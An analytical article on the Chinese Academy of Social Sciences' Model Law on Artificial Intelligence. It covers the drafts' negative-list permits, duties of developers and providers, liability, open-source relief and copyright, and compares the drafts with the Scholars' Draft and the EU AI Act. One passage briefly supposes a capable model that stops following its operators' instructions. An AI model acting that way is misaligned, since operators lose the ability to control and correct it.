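# The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and the case for a single Chinese AI law

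## Who drafted the Model Law, and what rules China already had

The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence (人工智能示范法) is a draft statute that a group of Chinese legal scholars wrote for lawmakers to borrow from. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, leads the group. It published version 1.0 in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. None has legal force. China has no general AI statute and governs the technology through narrower rules, mostly issued by ministries and agencies. The Model Law was an early attempt to write out in full what a single law might contain.

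### AI in the ranks of Chinese law

Chinese legal rules come in ranks, and a rule has to conform to those above it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, count four ranks, from the top down:

- statutes (法律), which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes
- administrative regulations (行政法规), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues
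- departmental rules (部门规章), from ministries and agencies, alongside local regulations (地方性法规), from provinces and cities
- normative documents (规范性文件), a loose class of notices, opinions and guidelines

Technical standards are not part of this hierarchy, but they have considerable influence in practice. Firms must follow the mandatory ones. The rest are recommendations, though a firm that follows them may be presumed to have complied with the law, or may at least have useful evidence in court.

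In August 2023, nearly all of China's rules written specifically for AI belonged to the two lower ranks. The statutes that applied to AI were general. Criminal law covers fraud committed with AI as it does any other fraud, and the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, has provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals. Hunter Dorwart, then a lawyer at Bird & Bird, knew of no case in which anyone had enforced those provisions. Dorwart was writing in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum on version 1.0 that DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, put together within weeks of the draft's release. Legislators had also begun to address AI in bills on other subjects. In August 2023 they were considering a bill on academic degrees under which a student who had AI write a thesis could lose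 the degree.

None of the State Council's regulations, which rank one level below national laws, was specific to AI when version 1.0 of the Model Law came out, and according to Wang and colleagues this was still true in late 2024. The two that overlap most with AI both came after version 1.0. The regulation on protecting minors online took effect in January 2024, and the one on network data security in January 2025.

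The rules that did address AI directly were three sets of departmental rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of 2022, it had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which pick what users of video or shopping apps see next, and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for software that generates or alters images, voices and video, including deepfakes. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *China* (2023) that the CAC and six other regulators issued the third set, on generative AI services, on 13 July 2023, with effect from 15 August. Zhou's group also released its draft that August.

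All three sets of rules rely on an algorithm registry. Providers of certain recommendation, deep-synthesis and generative services must give the CAC detailed information before they offer the service in China, and the public can look up much of it. By August 2024 there were more than 2,500 registrations, about 1,900 of them for deep synthesis. Certain generative products must also undergo a security review. Each set of rules covers one kind of application, and none covers AI as such. A system that steers a warehouse robot, for example, would appear to fall outside all three.

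Local regulations added little. Shanghai's took effect in October 2022, but Wang and colleagues find that such texts mostly restate existing provisions and promote the local industry. Normative documents did more, covering individual fields such as finance, biometric identification and autonomous driving. There was also official ethics guidance from a national expert committee on AI governance, which published six basic requirements and eighteen more specific ones in September 2021. Yang describes them in *智能向善的新解法*, an article for the newspaper Legal Daily.

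### What the State Council announced in 2023

The State Council's legislative work plan for 2023, a yearly list of the bills and regulations that the cabinet means to work on, raised the prospect of an AI statute. Sources disagree about when the plan appeared. The DigiChina forum refers to a May announcement and Morrison Foerster gives 31 May, while the government's own English notice, State Council (2023), says the circular was released on 6 June. Most likely the document was dated 31 May and made public on 6 June. The legislature's separate plan may add to the confusion, since its Standing Committee released it on 29 May that year, according to NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023).

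The State Council's 2023 legislative plan made a modest commitment to an AI law. Its annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), sorts bills into two groups. The first lists 17 bills due to go to the Standing Committee for deliberation, each with the ministry or agency responsible for drafting it. The second lists 34 more that the State Council was only "preparing to submit" (预备提请), with no drafting body for any of them. The AI bill is in the second group, between a law on broadcasting and one on pharmacists.

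The State Council had said that it intended to work on an AI law, but not who would write it or when a draft would appear. English accounts tend to be imprecise about this. Wang and colleagues place the AI bill under draft laws "to be Submitted", without mentioning that the annex lists the seventeen bills separately from the rest. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) is closer to the text, describing a plan to prepare a draft for review. Later plans have changed the wording, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide from 2026, still reports no official draft.

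### The drafting group and the standing of its text

Zhou Hui's group moved to fill this gap about two months later. In August 2023 Zhou was deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at CASS and chaired a research project there on AI ethics and regulation. By January 2026 China Daily was describing Zhou as an associate research fellow at the CASS Institute of Law. The institute publishes the Annual Report on Rule of Law in China, whose 2024 edition treated 2023 as the first year of a new era in both supervising and developing AI, according to China Daily's *China steps up legal efforts to build digital power, clean cyberspace* (2024).

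The project behind the draft had a narrower subject than the draft itself. The heading of version 1.0, available in English in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), mentions no ministry and attributes the text to a CASS research group studying how far China had got in building a system of ethics review and regulation for AI. CASS classed the work as a "major national condition research project", roughly a large survey of conditions in the country.

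"Expert suggestion drafts" (专家建议稿) are common in Chinese lawmaking. Once the government has announced that it will draft a law, one or more groups of scholars may write their own proposals. Some feed directly into the official work, and parts of them are recognisable in the bill that the legislature releases for public comment. Others have little influence. The DigiChina forum gives privacy law as an example. A government office asked a team that included Zhou Hanhua, another CASS scholar, to work on the subject, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. When officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that hardly anything from the 2005 text is visible in the statute that took effect in 2021.

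That team was at least working at the government's request. An expert draft has no legal force, and lawmakers are free to ignore it. In the explanatory note to version 1.0, Zhou's group offered the text only as a reference for legislative work and said to expect a version 2.0. The draft is good evidence of what one well-placed group of scholars wanted in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what the government intends.

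Other groups have also drafted AI laws for China. A rival group under Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun circulated its proposal, the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that four institutes, three of them at Zhejiang University, published "version 1.0" of another expert draft in October 2026. Scholars who spoke to Caixin said this draft is meant to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

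### Three versions

Version 1.0 drew enough attention abroad that Concordia AI, a consultancy that works on AI safety in China, organised the English translation within the month. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the translators used "safety", "security" or "safety/security" depending on what they thought each article was about.

Version 2.0, which involved a much wider group, came out on 16 April 2024. CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch with several universities, including Tsinghua, Tongji and Shanghai Jiao Tong, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The new material dealt mainly with open-source AI and intellectual property, and the group planned translations into English, French and Spanish. The drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included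 government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). This gives the group a connection to officials that the heading of version 1.0 does not show, though advising the government is not the same as drafting on its behalf.

The group released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for cyber and information law. Yang picks out two new features, namely ethics governance throughout a technology's life cycle and a mechanism for assessing and adjusting policy as the technology changes. The English text, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, followed on 28 June 2025 in an online record under the names of Zhou, Cao and colleagues. The record describes 3.0 as the "second iteration" of the Model Law, but it is the third. The record of *The Model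 Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) correctly uses the same phrase, so somebody probably copied it from there. No version 4.0 seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The record of version 3.0 lists thirty drafters, including Wang and all four colleagues who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. Their involvement has little bearing on the paper's account of which rules exist, but it matters more for the paper's comparison of the Model Law with the Scholars' Draft, because they helped draft the Model Law.

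### The layout of version 1.0

Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. It covers the development, provision and use of AI inside China, and activity abroad that affects China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its people and organisations. It defines AI broadly as automated systems that operate with some autonomy, serve particular goals, and can influence a physical or virtual environment through means such as prediction, recommendation and decision-making.

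| Chapter | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General principles | 1–14 |
| 2 | State support for AI: computing power, data, training of specialists, funding | 15–22 |
| 3 | Permits and the "negative list" of products and services that need them | 23–32 |
| 4 | Duties of developers and providers | 33–50 |
| 5 | The regulator and its tools | 51–60 |
| 6 | Penalties and liability | 61–70 |
| 7 | Definitions and entry into force | 71–73 |

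Much of this is uncontroversial, and chapter 2 in particular could appear in almost any Chinese industrial plan. Debate has centred on the permits in chapter 3, the duties in chapter 4 and the resulting liability, and whether China should have a single AI statute at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法*, is a set of short essays whose contributors include Zhou Hui and the leaders of the rival draft. The journal editors who introduced it wrote that by 2024 most Chinese legal academics favoured moving faster towards a single statute, but that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were all still in considerable dispute.

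## Which AI activities would need a government permit

Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, a regulator would publish a "negative list" (负面清单) of AI products and services. Anyone who wanted to develop or offer something on the list would need a permit first. For everything else, the provider would only have to file some information with the regulator.

The drafters wanted strict control of a few activities and light control of the rest. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, reports that they describe the list in their explanatory note as a way to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, also thought that consumers' distrust was limiting the AI industry's growth and that clear obligations could improve the business environment.

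The group chose a list instead of sorting all AI systems into graded risk levels. In a May 2024 essay in the collection by Yang and colleagues, Zhou Hui argued that AI changes quickly, and that if the criteria for each level were unclear, companies would find it hard to plan and would spend more on compliance. A list should make it clearer whether a product needs a permit, since the product is either on it or not.

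### Getting and keeping a permit

A new regulator, the National AI Office, would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23 of version 1.0, in the translation DigiChina published, the Office would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider how much harm would be done to national security, the public interest, the economic order or people's rights if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI.

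The Office would have to publish the first list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73) and publish any revision promptly. The draft has no grace period for products already on sale when a revision adds them to the list.

Companies would need a permit before they develop a listed product as well as before they release it (Article 24). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), however, describes the list as covering models that need government permission before deployment. Requiring a permit before development matters most for large models, because a company could otherwise train a dangerous model before asking for permission.

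Version 1.0 has no exemption for research either. It defines a developer as any person or organisation that does work such as designing algorithms, labelling data or training models, so a university laboratory would need a permit to work on a listed product. Han Xuzhi, a law professor in Shanghai, argued in the collection by Yang and colleagues that China's law should cover development but leave out pure science, because otherwise many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties meant for companies.

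Article 25 sets the conditions for a permit. The applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs:

- dedicated staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance
- working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review
- technical safeguards and an emergency plan
- suitable premises, facilities and funding

An individual therefore could not get a permit, and neither could a foreign company without a Chinese entity. A foreign company's Chinese subsidiary apparently could if a Chinese citizen ran it, because the article does not mention ownership.

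The application must include a safety assessment report and a summary of the logs from the technical safeguards (Article 26). These requirements make sense for a finished product but are odd for a development permit, which the company must obtain before it has built anything to assess. The procedure seems to have been written for release and then applied to development too.

The Office would have 10 working days for a preliminary check of the papers and 45 days to reach a decision, and it could extend the 45 days by 10 (Article 27). In the English translation, the first period starts when the Office receives the application and the second when it accepts it. The Chinese text uses the same word (受理) for both, so the 45 days probably include the preliminary check. If the Office refuses an application, it must give its reasons in writing. The draft does not specify what happens if the Office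 misses the deadline.

Each permit would state its duration and scope. The holder would have to apply again before exceeding that scope, and whenever a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changed the AI's risks (Article 29). The article sets no minimum size for the change in risk and, read literally, would cover reductions too. This could be the most burdensome rule in the chapter for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

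If a permit holder breaks the law and has a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, the Office may suspend the permit and set a deadline for correcting the problems. It may revoke the permit if the holder misses the deadline, or if another incident or penalty follows the suspension (Article 28).

Anyone who develops or provides a listed product without a permit, or beyond the scope of one, faces an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 63). In both the Chinese and the English, Article 63 mistakenly cites Article 32, which lets the public ask the Office questions about listed activities. The intended reference must be Article 24. A more serious flaw is that the fine is based only on revenue, so a start-up that earned nothing the year before would owe nothing, although the Office could still order it to stop.

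### Filing, and what changed after version 1.0

A provider whose product is not on the list can launch it before filing any papers. It then has 10 working days to send the regulator its contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm in it, a safety self-assessment and a text for publication (Article 44). If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to record them, issue a filing number and publish it. If papers are missing, the regulator has 10 working days to ask for them (Article 45). The provider must report later changes within 10 working days. Neither article allows the regulator to reject complete papers because it dislikes the product.

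This is lighter than China's existing rules, which require certain providers to register before offering a service. It might not stay light, because filing in China can become demanding. Conventus Law, a legal news site, warns that under China's later rules on companion AI, multinationals may face a filing requirement that works much like a licence. Version 1.0 would also keep a separate security review for AI that might affect national security. Hunter Dorwart pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the draft's filings and security assessments could overlap with the ones companies must already complete.

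Version 2.0 narrowed the filing duty. According to Zhou Hui's essay, providers of unlisted AI would have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, which the essay does not specify. Anyone who only develops AI would not have to file. Listed products would still need a permit for both development and release. Zhou Hui wanted to reduce the burden of reviews and approvals while still guarding against the main risks.

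The exemption for development changes little, because Article 44 of version 1.0 already required only providers to file. An unlisted developer that offered no product had nothing to file. The user threshold is the main difference. It may predate version 2.0, since the group issued a version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

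The threshold would spare small companies a good deal of paperwork, but it would also give the regulator less information. Under version 1.0, the regulator would receive a self-assessment for every unlisted product on the market and could use these to decide what to add to the list. With a threshold, it would have to learn about risky products with few users some other way. The number of users is a poor measure of danger, since software that controls a power grid may have a single customer. The drafters would presumably put such software on the list, but that requires the regulator to know about it.

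Version 3.0 seems to have left the permit system unchanged. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that this version keeps licensing for high-risk applications, and the newsletter describes no changes to permits or filing. Zhou and colleagues still describe a licensing and registry regime based on a negative list in their own summary. Neither account gives a user threshold.

### An invented example

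Suppose version 1.0 of the law is in force, and a company in Hangzhou wants to build an app that advises people with diabetes on their insulin doses. The company is ready to begin on 2 March 2027, and development will take five months.

| Stage | If such apps are on the list | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | The Office accepts an application on 2 March and must decide by 16 April, or by 26 April if it extends the period | Nothing to do; work starts on 2 March |
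| Before release | The Office accepts a second application on 28 September and must decide by 12 November, or by 22 November with an extension | Nothing to do; the app launches on 2 August |
| After release | The company displays its permit number | The company files by 16 August |

In the worst case, the listed app reaches patients sixteen weeks later than the unlisted one, if the Office meets its deadlines and grants both permits. A single permit might cover both stages and remove the second wait, but the wording is ambiguous.

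Under version 2.0, a listed app would still need permits. Zhou Hui's essay gives no time limits or fines, so the dates in the table apply only to version 1.0. For an unlisted app, the result depends on the missing threshold. China's companion-AI rules may give a rough idea of the scale. According to Conventus Law, they require a security assessment from providers with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If version 2.0 set its threshold at one million registered users, the company could launch on 2 August and file nothing until the app reached that number.

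Suppose the company had revenue of 300 million yuan in 2026. If it releases a listed app in 2027 without a permit, the fine under version 1.0 could reach 4% of that revenue, or 12 million yuan. If the app is unlisted and the company fails to file, the regulator would first warn the company and order it to correct the breach, and could fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refused. In serious cases, the fine for not filing could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue (Article 61).

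So this company could in theory pay over four times as much for failing to file as for operating without a permit. For any company with revenue below 1.25 billion yuan, the maximum fine for not filing is the higher of the two. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. The Office could probably avoid this result, because a company without a permit would most likely also be breaching the extra duties for listed products, which falls under Article 61.

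### Does the list cover the right things?

Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both objected in the DigiChina forum that the effect of the permit requirement depends almost entirely on what is on the list, which the draft leaves open. Jason Zhou expected regulators to struggle to write the list, and noted that the draft does not explain how it would relate to the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics reviews. Shi said the draft had no details or criteria for the list, and warned that a long, broad or vague one could still hold the technology back.

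Shi overstates this a little, because Article 23 does name factors. But the draft does not say how to weigh importance against harm or how much of either is enough, and it does not require the Office to consult anyone outside government. Letting a regulator write the list makes sense, since a list fixed in the statute would soon be out of date. But it weakens Zhou Hui's argument against risk levels, because a list that nobody has seen would leave companies as unable to plan as unclear levels would. Six months' notice is also short for a company that has already spent two years on a product.

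Read literally, the factors also leave out harm from an AI system's own mistakes. The Office would consider the harm if someone attacked or tampered with a system, or obtained or used it illegally. That does not cover the insulin app getting a dose wrong when nobody has attacked it and the patient is using it lawfully. The wording closely resembles a provision of China's Data Security Law of 2021, which ranks data by its importance and by the harm if someone alters, destroys, leaks or misuses it. This works for data because a database generally does no harm until somebody loses or misuses it, whereas an AI system can do harm without outside interference.

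In practice the gap may be fairly small. If tampering with an app could kill a patient, a malfunction probably could too, so the Office would have grounds to list the app anyway. The gap matters more for harms that can occur without an attack, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a capable model that stops following its operators' instructions. The drafters were aware of risks like these, since they required permit holders to have staff for human supervision and to reapply when the AI's risks change for technical reasons, but they left them out of the test for listing. A simple fix would be to classify AI by its importance and the harm it might cause, with no condition about attacks, as Zhang Linghan, a leader of the rival Scholars' Draft, proposed in the collection by Yang and colleagues.

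A product on the negative list is legal for anyone who has a permit, but some commentators have misread this. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, described a list of AI firms and services that are "off-limits". Costigan may have been thinking of the separate negative list in Article 59. Under that article, the Office could list foreign organisations and individuals whose AI activities harm China or its citizens, and then restrict or ban their AI work in China. Dan Clarke, president of the software company Truyo, reversed the meaning of the permit list in *China's Proposed AI Law and the EU AI Act*, saying that anything not on it would face significant hurdles.

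### Registration or bans instead of permits

The Scholars' Draft of March 2024 has no negative list. It would give developers and providers of "critical AI" extra duties on internal organisation, risk assessment, disclosure and emergency response. Zhang describes critical AI as covering AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. According to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, developers and providers would also have to register these systems with the government and have them tested every year for safety and security.

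The insulin app would almost certainly be critical AI. Its maker would have to register it and arrange the yearly tests, but could build and release it without waiting for approval. Zhang defends this largely on competitive grounds. China is still catching up with the leader in AI, so Zhang thinks the law should lighten companies' duties and leave them some room for error.

Unlike registration, a permit can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it or even trains it. That is worth a delay of some weeks if the regulator can tell within 45 days which systems are dangerous, and much less if it mostly checks paperwork. The conditions in Article 25 suggest that the regulator would check a lot of paperwork, because most of them concern the applicant's staff, systems and premises, and none sets a level of safety that the AI itself has to reach.

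The Scholars' Draft is also vague. AI Safety in China criticizes its criteria for this, and the "certain" level for foundation models is as undefined as anything in Article 23. But the draft names its categories in the law itself, so the maker of a medical app could make a decent guess about its status before any regulator had published anything.

Jason Zhou saw some resemblance between the Model Law and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, because both regulate AI according to risk. The EU's law bans a few practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. It sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which it lists in annexes, and transparency duties for certain others. General-purpose models have separate rules. Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance and do not need a government permit.

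Version 1.0 is stricter than the EU's law on the products it lists, but it does not ban any type of application, as Dorwart noted. Article 14 does prohibit certain content and conduct, such as generating material that incites subversion. The Office could refuse a permit for a social-scoring system, but no rule specifically requires it to. If the system were not on the list, its provider would only have to file. Yang Jianjun, the other leader of the Scholars' Draft, argued in the collection by Yang and colleagues that the law should forbid certain evaluations of people based on biometric data such as faces or fingerprints, and prevent social scoring and the detection of emotions at work and in education.

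## What developers and providers would have to do, and who would be liable

Version 1.0 of the Model Law would put duties on everyone who builds or offers AI, whether or not their products are on the negative list. It divides these duties between developers, who build AI, and providers, who offer it to customers, though one company can be both. Qiheng Chen, writing in the DigiChina forum, saw this distinction as major progress over China's rules on generative AI, which treat the whole supply chain as service providers.

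Providers have most of the obligations, but they often need the developer's help to meet them. A company selling a recruitment tool built on someone else's model cannot explain why the tool rejected an applicant if the model's developer refuses to help. Version 1.0 therefore requires developers to assist with disclosures and explanations (Articles 35 and 36) and to share their risk records (Article 38). Chen expected this to stop developers from using contract terms or claims of business secrecy to escape responsibility. Developers could still partly rely on secrecy, because Article 38 also protects their trade secrets when they share risk records.

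In DigiChina's translation, the main duties divide like this:

| | Developers | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test for security; prevent bias in training data, labelling and design | Test for security; identify and assess risks |
| Towards users | Help providers with disclosures and explanations | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI, unless it is obvious; describe how the product works and how to complain; explain decisions that greatly affect users' rights |
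| During use | Fix flaws and warn providers of incidents | Control bias in inputs and outputs; keep automatic logs; audit for legal compliance at least every two years |
| On closing a service | None specific | Give 30 working days' notice, then delete users' personal information within 30 working days |

Developers and providers must also carry out safety assessments and ethics reviews (Articles 39 and 40), but the draft leaves their content to other national rules.

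Some of these provisions are weaker than they sound. Article 46 does not require providers to use an outside auditor or send the results to anyone. Article 36 gives the "user" a right to an explanation, and in the recruitment example the user is probably the employer. The rejected applicant would then have to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law, which already lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

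### One incident, step by step

Article 34 sets out what each company must do when there is a security incident. Suppose the Hangzhou company builds its insulin app on a foundation model from a company in Beijing. An update makes the model confuse two units of blood sugar, and the app starts recommending the wrong doses. The draft does not define "security incident", but the Chinese word for "security" also covers safety, so this would probably count.

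1. The Hangzhou company must act immediately, for example by switching off the dosing feature. It must tell patients promptly and report to the regulator what happened, how far the problem reaches, what it has done and what patients can do.
2. If its measures effectively prevent harm to patients, it may choose not to tell them. The regulator can overrule that choice.
3. It must notify the Beijing company, which has to investigate immediately.
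4. If the Beijing company finds that the problem arose during research and development, it must alert the other providers that use the model. It must also suspend or withdraw its product until it has solved the problem.
5. Those providers, perhaps including a hospital with its own chatbot, must then take measures themselves.

Without such a procedure, the hospital might learn of the flaw only from its own patients. But the Beijing company investigates itself, and it has a strong reason to blame the app, because if it finds a fault in its own model, it must withdraw the model from every customer. Read literally, the article requires withdrawal even if the fault affects only dosing advice.

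Article 34 also sets no deadline in hours. China's regulation on network data security is stricter, giving generative AI companies 24 hours to report a data breach, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation*.

### Listed systems and foundation models

Developers of AI on the negative list must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess safety during development (Article 42). Providers of listed AI have similar duties and must also make sure people can intervene or take over at any time while the AI is running by itself (Article 50).

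The takeover rule could matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that China's existing rules do not cover agents themselves, and cover their actions only through the provider's liability for the service. Article 50 would go further, but it would bind only providers, and only for agents on the list. Whether anyone can safely interrupt an agent depends largely on how the developer built it, and Article 42 would only require developers to cooperate.

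Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, listed or not. They must manage risks to national security, the public interest, people's rights and the economic order. They must write fair rules for the companies that build on their models, help those companies comply, and cut off any that seriously break the law. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

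Much of this closely follows Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which covers large internet platforms. That article also requires platforms to set up an independent body mainly of outsiders, set fair rules for businesses on the platform, stop serving serious violators, and publish regular social responsibility reports. The drafters made the reports yearly and changed the subject from personal information to AI models.

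Jason Zhou, in the DigiChina forum, took Article 43 as one sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on the risks of the most advanced AI. The borrowing weakens that evidence, since the drafters may have thought of model developers mainly as a new kind of platform. Zhou also described the yearly report as the independent body's work, but under the text of Article 43, the developer publishes it.

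The duty to cut off violators could cause problems, because a model developer would have to decide whether a customer, possibly a competitor, had seriously broken the law, and Article 43 gives the customer no appeal. The same article does offer some protection by forbidding developers to abuse a dominant market position.

Version 1.0 doesn't define a foundation model, but Article 90 of Version 3.0 defines it as a general-purpose model whose training has taken a certain amount of computing power. The regulator would set that amount and update it regularly.

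### Fines and compensation

Under version 1.0, the regulator would first warn a company that breached its duties, order it to put things right and confiscate any illegal gains. It could also make the company suspend the service. If the company refused to comply or the case was serious, it would face the same fines as for failing to file. The managers responsible could also be fined up to 1 million yuan (Article 61).

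Article 61 applies to breaches of Articles 34 to 51. That leaves out Article 33, which contains the duty to test AI before release, and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks. The drafters almost certainly meant Articles 33 to 50, the whole chapter on duties. The fine for filing false information with the regulator is also oddly low. Under Article 64, a provider would pay at most 100,000 yuan, a tenth of the maximum fine for refusing to file.

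People harmed by AI could sue for compensation under Article 66. In Chinese law, an injured person normally has to prove that the other side was at fault. Under Article 66, the developer or provider would instead have to prove that it was not at fault.

The Personal Information Protection Law has the same reversal, but Article 66 of the draft applies it only if the company has failed to fulfil its duties under the AI law. If the injured person has to prove that failure, the reversal helps them much less. A patient who took a wrong dose would need to know what testing the Hangzhou company had done, and the evidence would be in the company's files. The draft gives the patient a right to an explanation but no right to see those files.

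Article 66 also does not divide the damages between developer and provider. The Hangzhou company could argue that it had tested the app properly and that the fault lay in the model. The Beijing company could reply that it had tested the model properly and that nobody should have used a general model to calculate insulin doses. If the court accepted both arguments, the patient would receive no damages.

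When AI infringes the rights of many people, prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the regulator could sue on the public's behalf (Article 67). This would help where each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. The article covers only AI that someone provides in breach of the law, so a company that develops AI but does not provide it seemingly could not be sued this way.

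Article 69 offers leniency to companies that improve their compliance. If an evaluation finds the improvements good enough, the regulator is to treat the breach as minor and waive the penalty, and prosecutors may decide not to bring criminal charges. The article has no exception for serious or repeated breaches and does not specify who does the evaluation. Victims could still claim compensation, but they would be less protected from harm in the first place, because a company that expects leniency has less reason to comply.

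### Relief for open-source AI

Chen mainly objected that version 1.0 treats open-source models like any others. Anyone who offers AI services to the public counts as a provider, so a graduate student who puts a free model online would apparently have to keep logs and carry out an audit every two years. Chen doubted that researchers could afford this. Chen also argued that open models spread knowledge and put pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models private. The incident procedure is also a poor fit for open models, since a developer may not know who has downloaded its model and cannot withdraw the copies.

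Version 2.0 added reduced liability for free, open-source AI, and version 3.0 keeps the rule in Article 83. Someone who offers free, open-source code modules for building AI bears no legal liability if they clearly disclose the modules' functions and risks. For those who offer free, open-source AI itself, liability may be reduced or removed, but only if they can show that they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken suitable safety measures.

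This does little to help Chen's researchers, because a student probably cannot afford such a system, even if a large company that gives its models away can. Zhou Hui's essay in the collection by Yang and colleagues does call for special compliance guidelines for open-source AI, which might make the standard easier to meet.

The exemption would leave some victims without compensation. Someone injured by a product built on an open model could still sue the company that sold the product. But if the company proved that the flaw was in the model and that the company itself was not at fault, and the model's developer was exempt, nobody would have to pay. Article 83 refers to "legal liability" in general and does not distinguish fines from compensation.

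Zhang Linghan's proposals in the same collection would leave victims better off. Zhang would exempt free, open-source AI from the law but make whoever builds on a foundation model liable for the result. Compliance would excuse companies only from administrative and criminal liability, so victims could still claim damages.

Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, objects to placing all the liability on the company that offers the service, because the company has little control over the underlying model. This arrangement may be unfair to the company, but it chose the model, earns money from the product, and can insure itself more easily than a patient can.

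### Overlap with data protection law

In the DigiChina forum, Hunter Dorwart worried about companies that must already follow China's data protection law. Dorwart thought they could handle some of the new work through existing processes such as impact assessments, record-keeping and privacy notices, but that dividing responsibility between companies would be harder.

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company may entrust another company to process data on its behalf. If the Hangzhou company sends patients' data to the Beijing company's model, the Beijing company may be its processor, bound to follow its instructions. Under the Model Law, the Beijing company would have its own duties as a foundation model developer, including to stop serving the Hangzhou company if it commits serious violations. Their contract would have to allow for both the Hangzhou company's instructions and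 the Beijing company's duties under the Model Law.

The later versions only partly address Dorwart's criticism. Zhou Hui writes that version 2.0 sets out the AI regulator's responsibilities more systematically, partly to avoid duplicate supervision. Zhou also suggests reducing developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models. That would remove some of the overlap but weaken protection for the people whose data is used in training. Zhou does not specify in the essay which duties to reduce.

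According to Zhou and colleagues, Version 3.0 would require an assessment of whether new and existing legal rules suit the changing technology. The assessment might reveal conflicts, but somebody would still have to resolve them. Neither description explains how the roles in the Model Law fit those in data protection law.

Dorwart's worry was well founded. Cheng reported in 2024 that companies struggled to tell how the official assessment of large models related to ethics review, and that the two partly overlapped. Duplicated work was still a grievance when the Zhejiang University draft appeared in October 2026.

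### Training data and copyright

Developers want to train their models on copyrighted books, articles and pictures. Cheng found that Chinese companies trained mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that copyright made it hard to gather high-quality Chinese material such as the academic papers in CNKI, a large commercial database.

Zhou Hui argues that an AI law should provide for both statutory licensing and fair use. Both would let developers use works without the authors' permission, but developers would have to pay the authors only under a statutory licence. Zhou Hui does not explain in the essay which works would fall under which rule.

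Version 3.0 recommends clarifying fair use for the training of open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). Authors could then go unpaid for work used to train models that anyone may download and build products on. Cheng proposed limiting fair use to cases where the developer transforms the work, does not interfere with its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the author's interests.

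The rival Scholars' Draft is also generous to developers. According to CSET's introduction to its English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the draft would allow copyrighted material to be used in training in most cases.

### The safe harbour and help for small firms

Version 3.0 adds a "safe harbour" that limits the liability of companies offering generative AI. Zhou and colleagues present it as a balance between innovation and accountability, particularly when the cause of the harm is unclear or many parties contributed to it. MLex describes it as covering infringement. Neither source gives its conditions. Chinese law already has a safe harbour for internet platforms, which can often avoid liability for what users post if they remove infringing material after a complaint. Cheng suggested a similar notice-and-removal rule for AI.

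A case that Just Security describes suggests how such a rule could disadvantage rights holders. Users of an image-generation platform had made pictures of Ultraman, a fictional character, and the company with exclusive rights to the character sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform's operator liable for contributing to the infringement. The operator had adapted an open-source model for particular uses, earned money from the images and taken too little care to prevent copying. Under a notice-and-removal rule, it might not have been liable until the rights holder found the pictures and complained, and removing them would not have stopped the model from making more.

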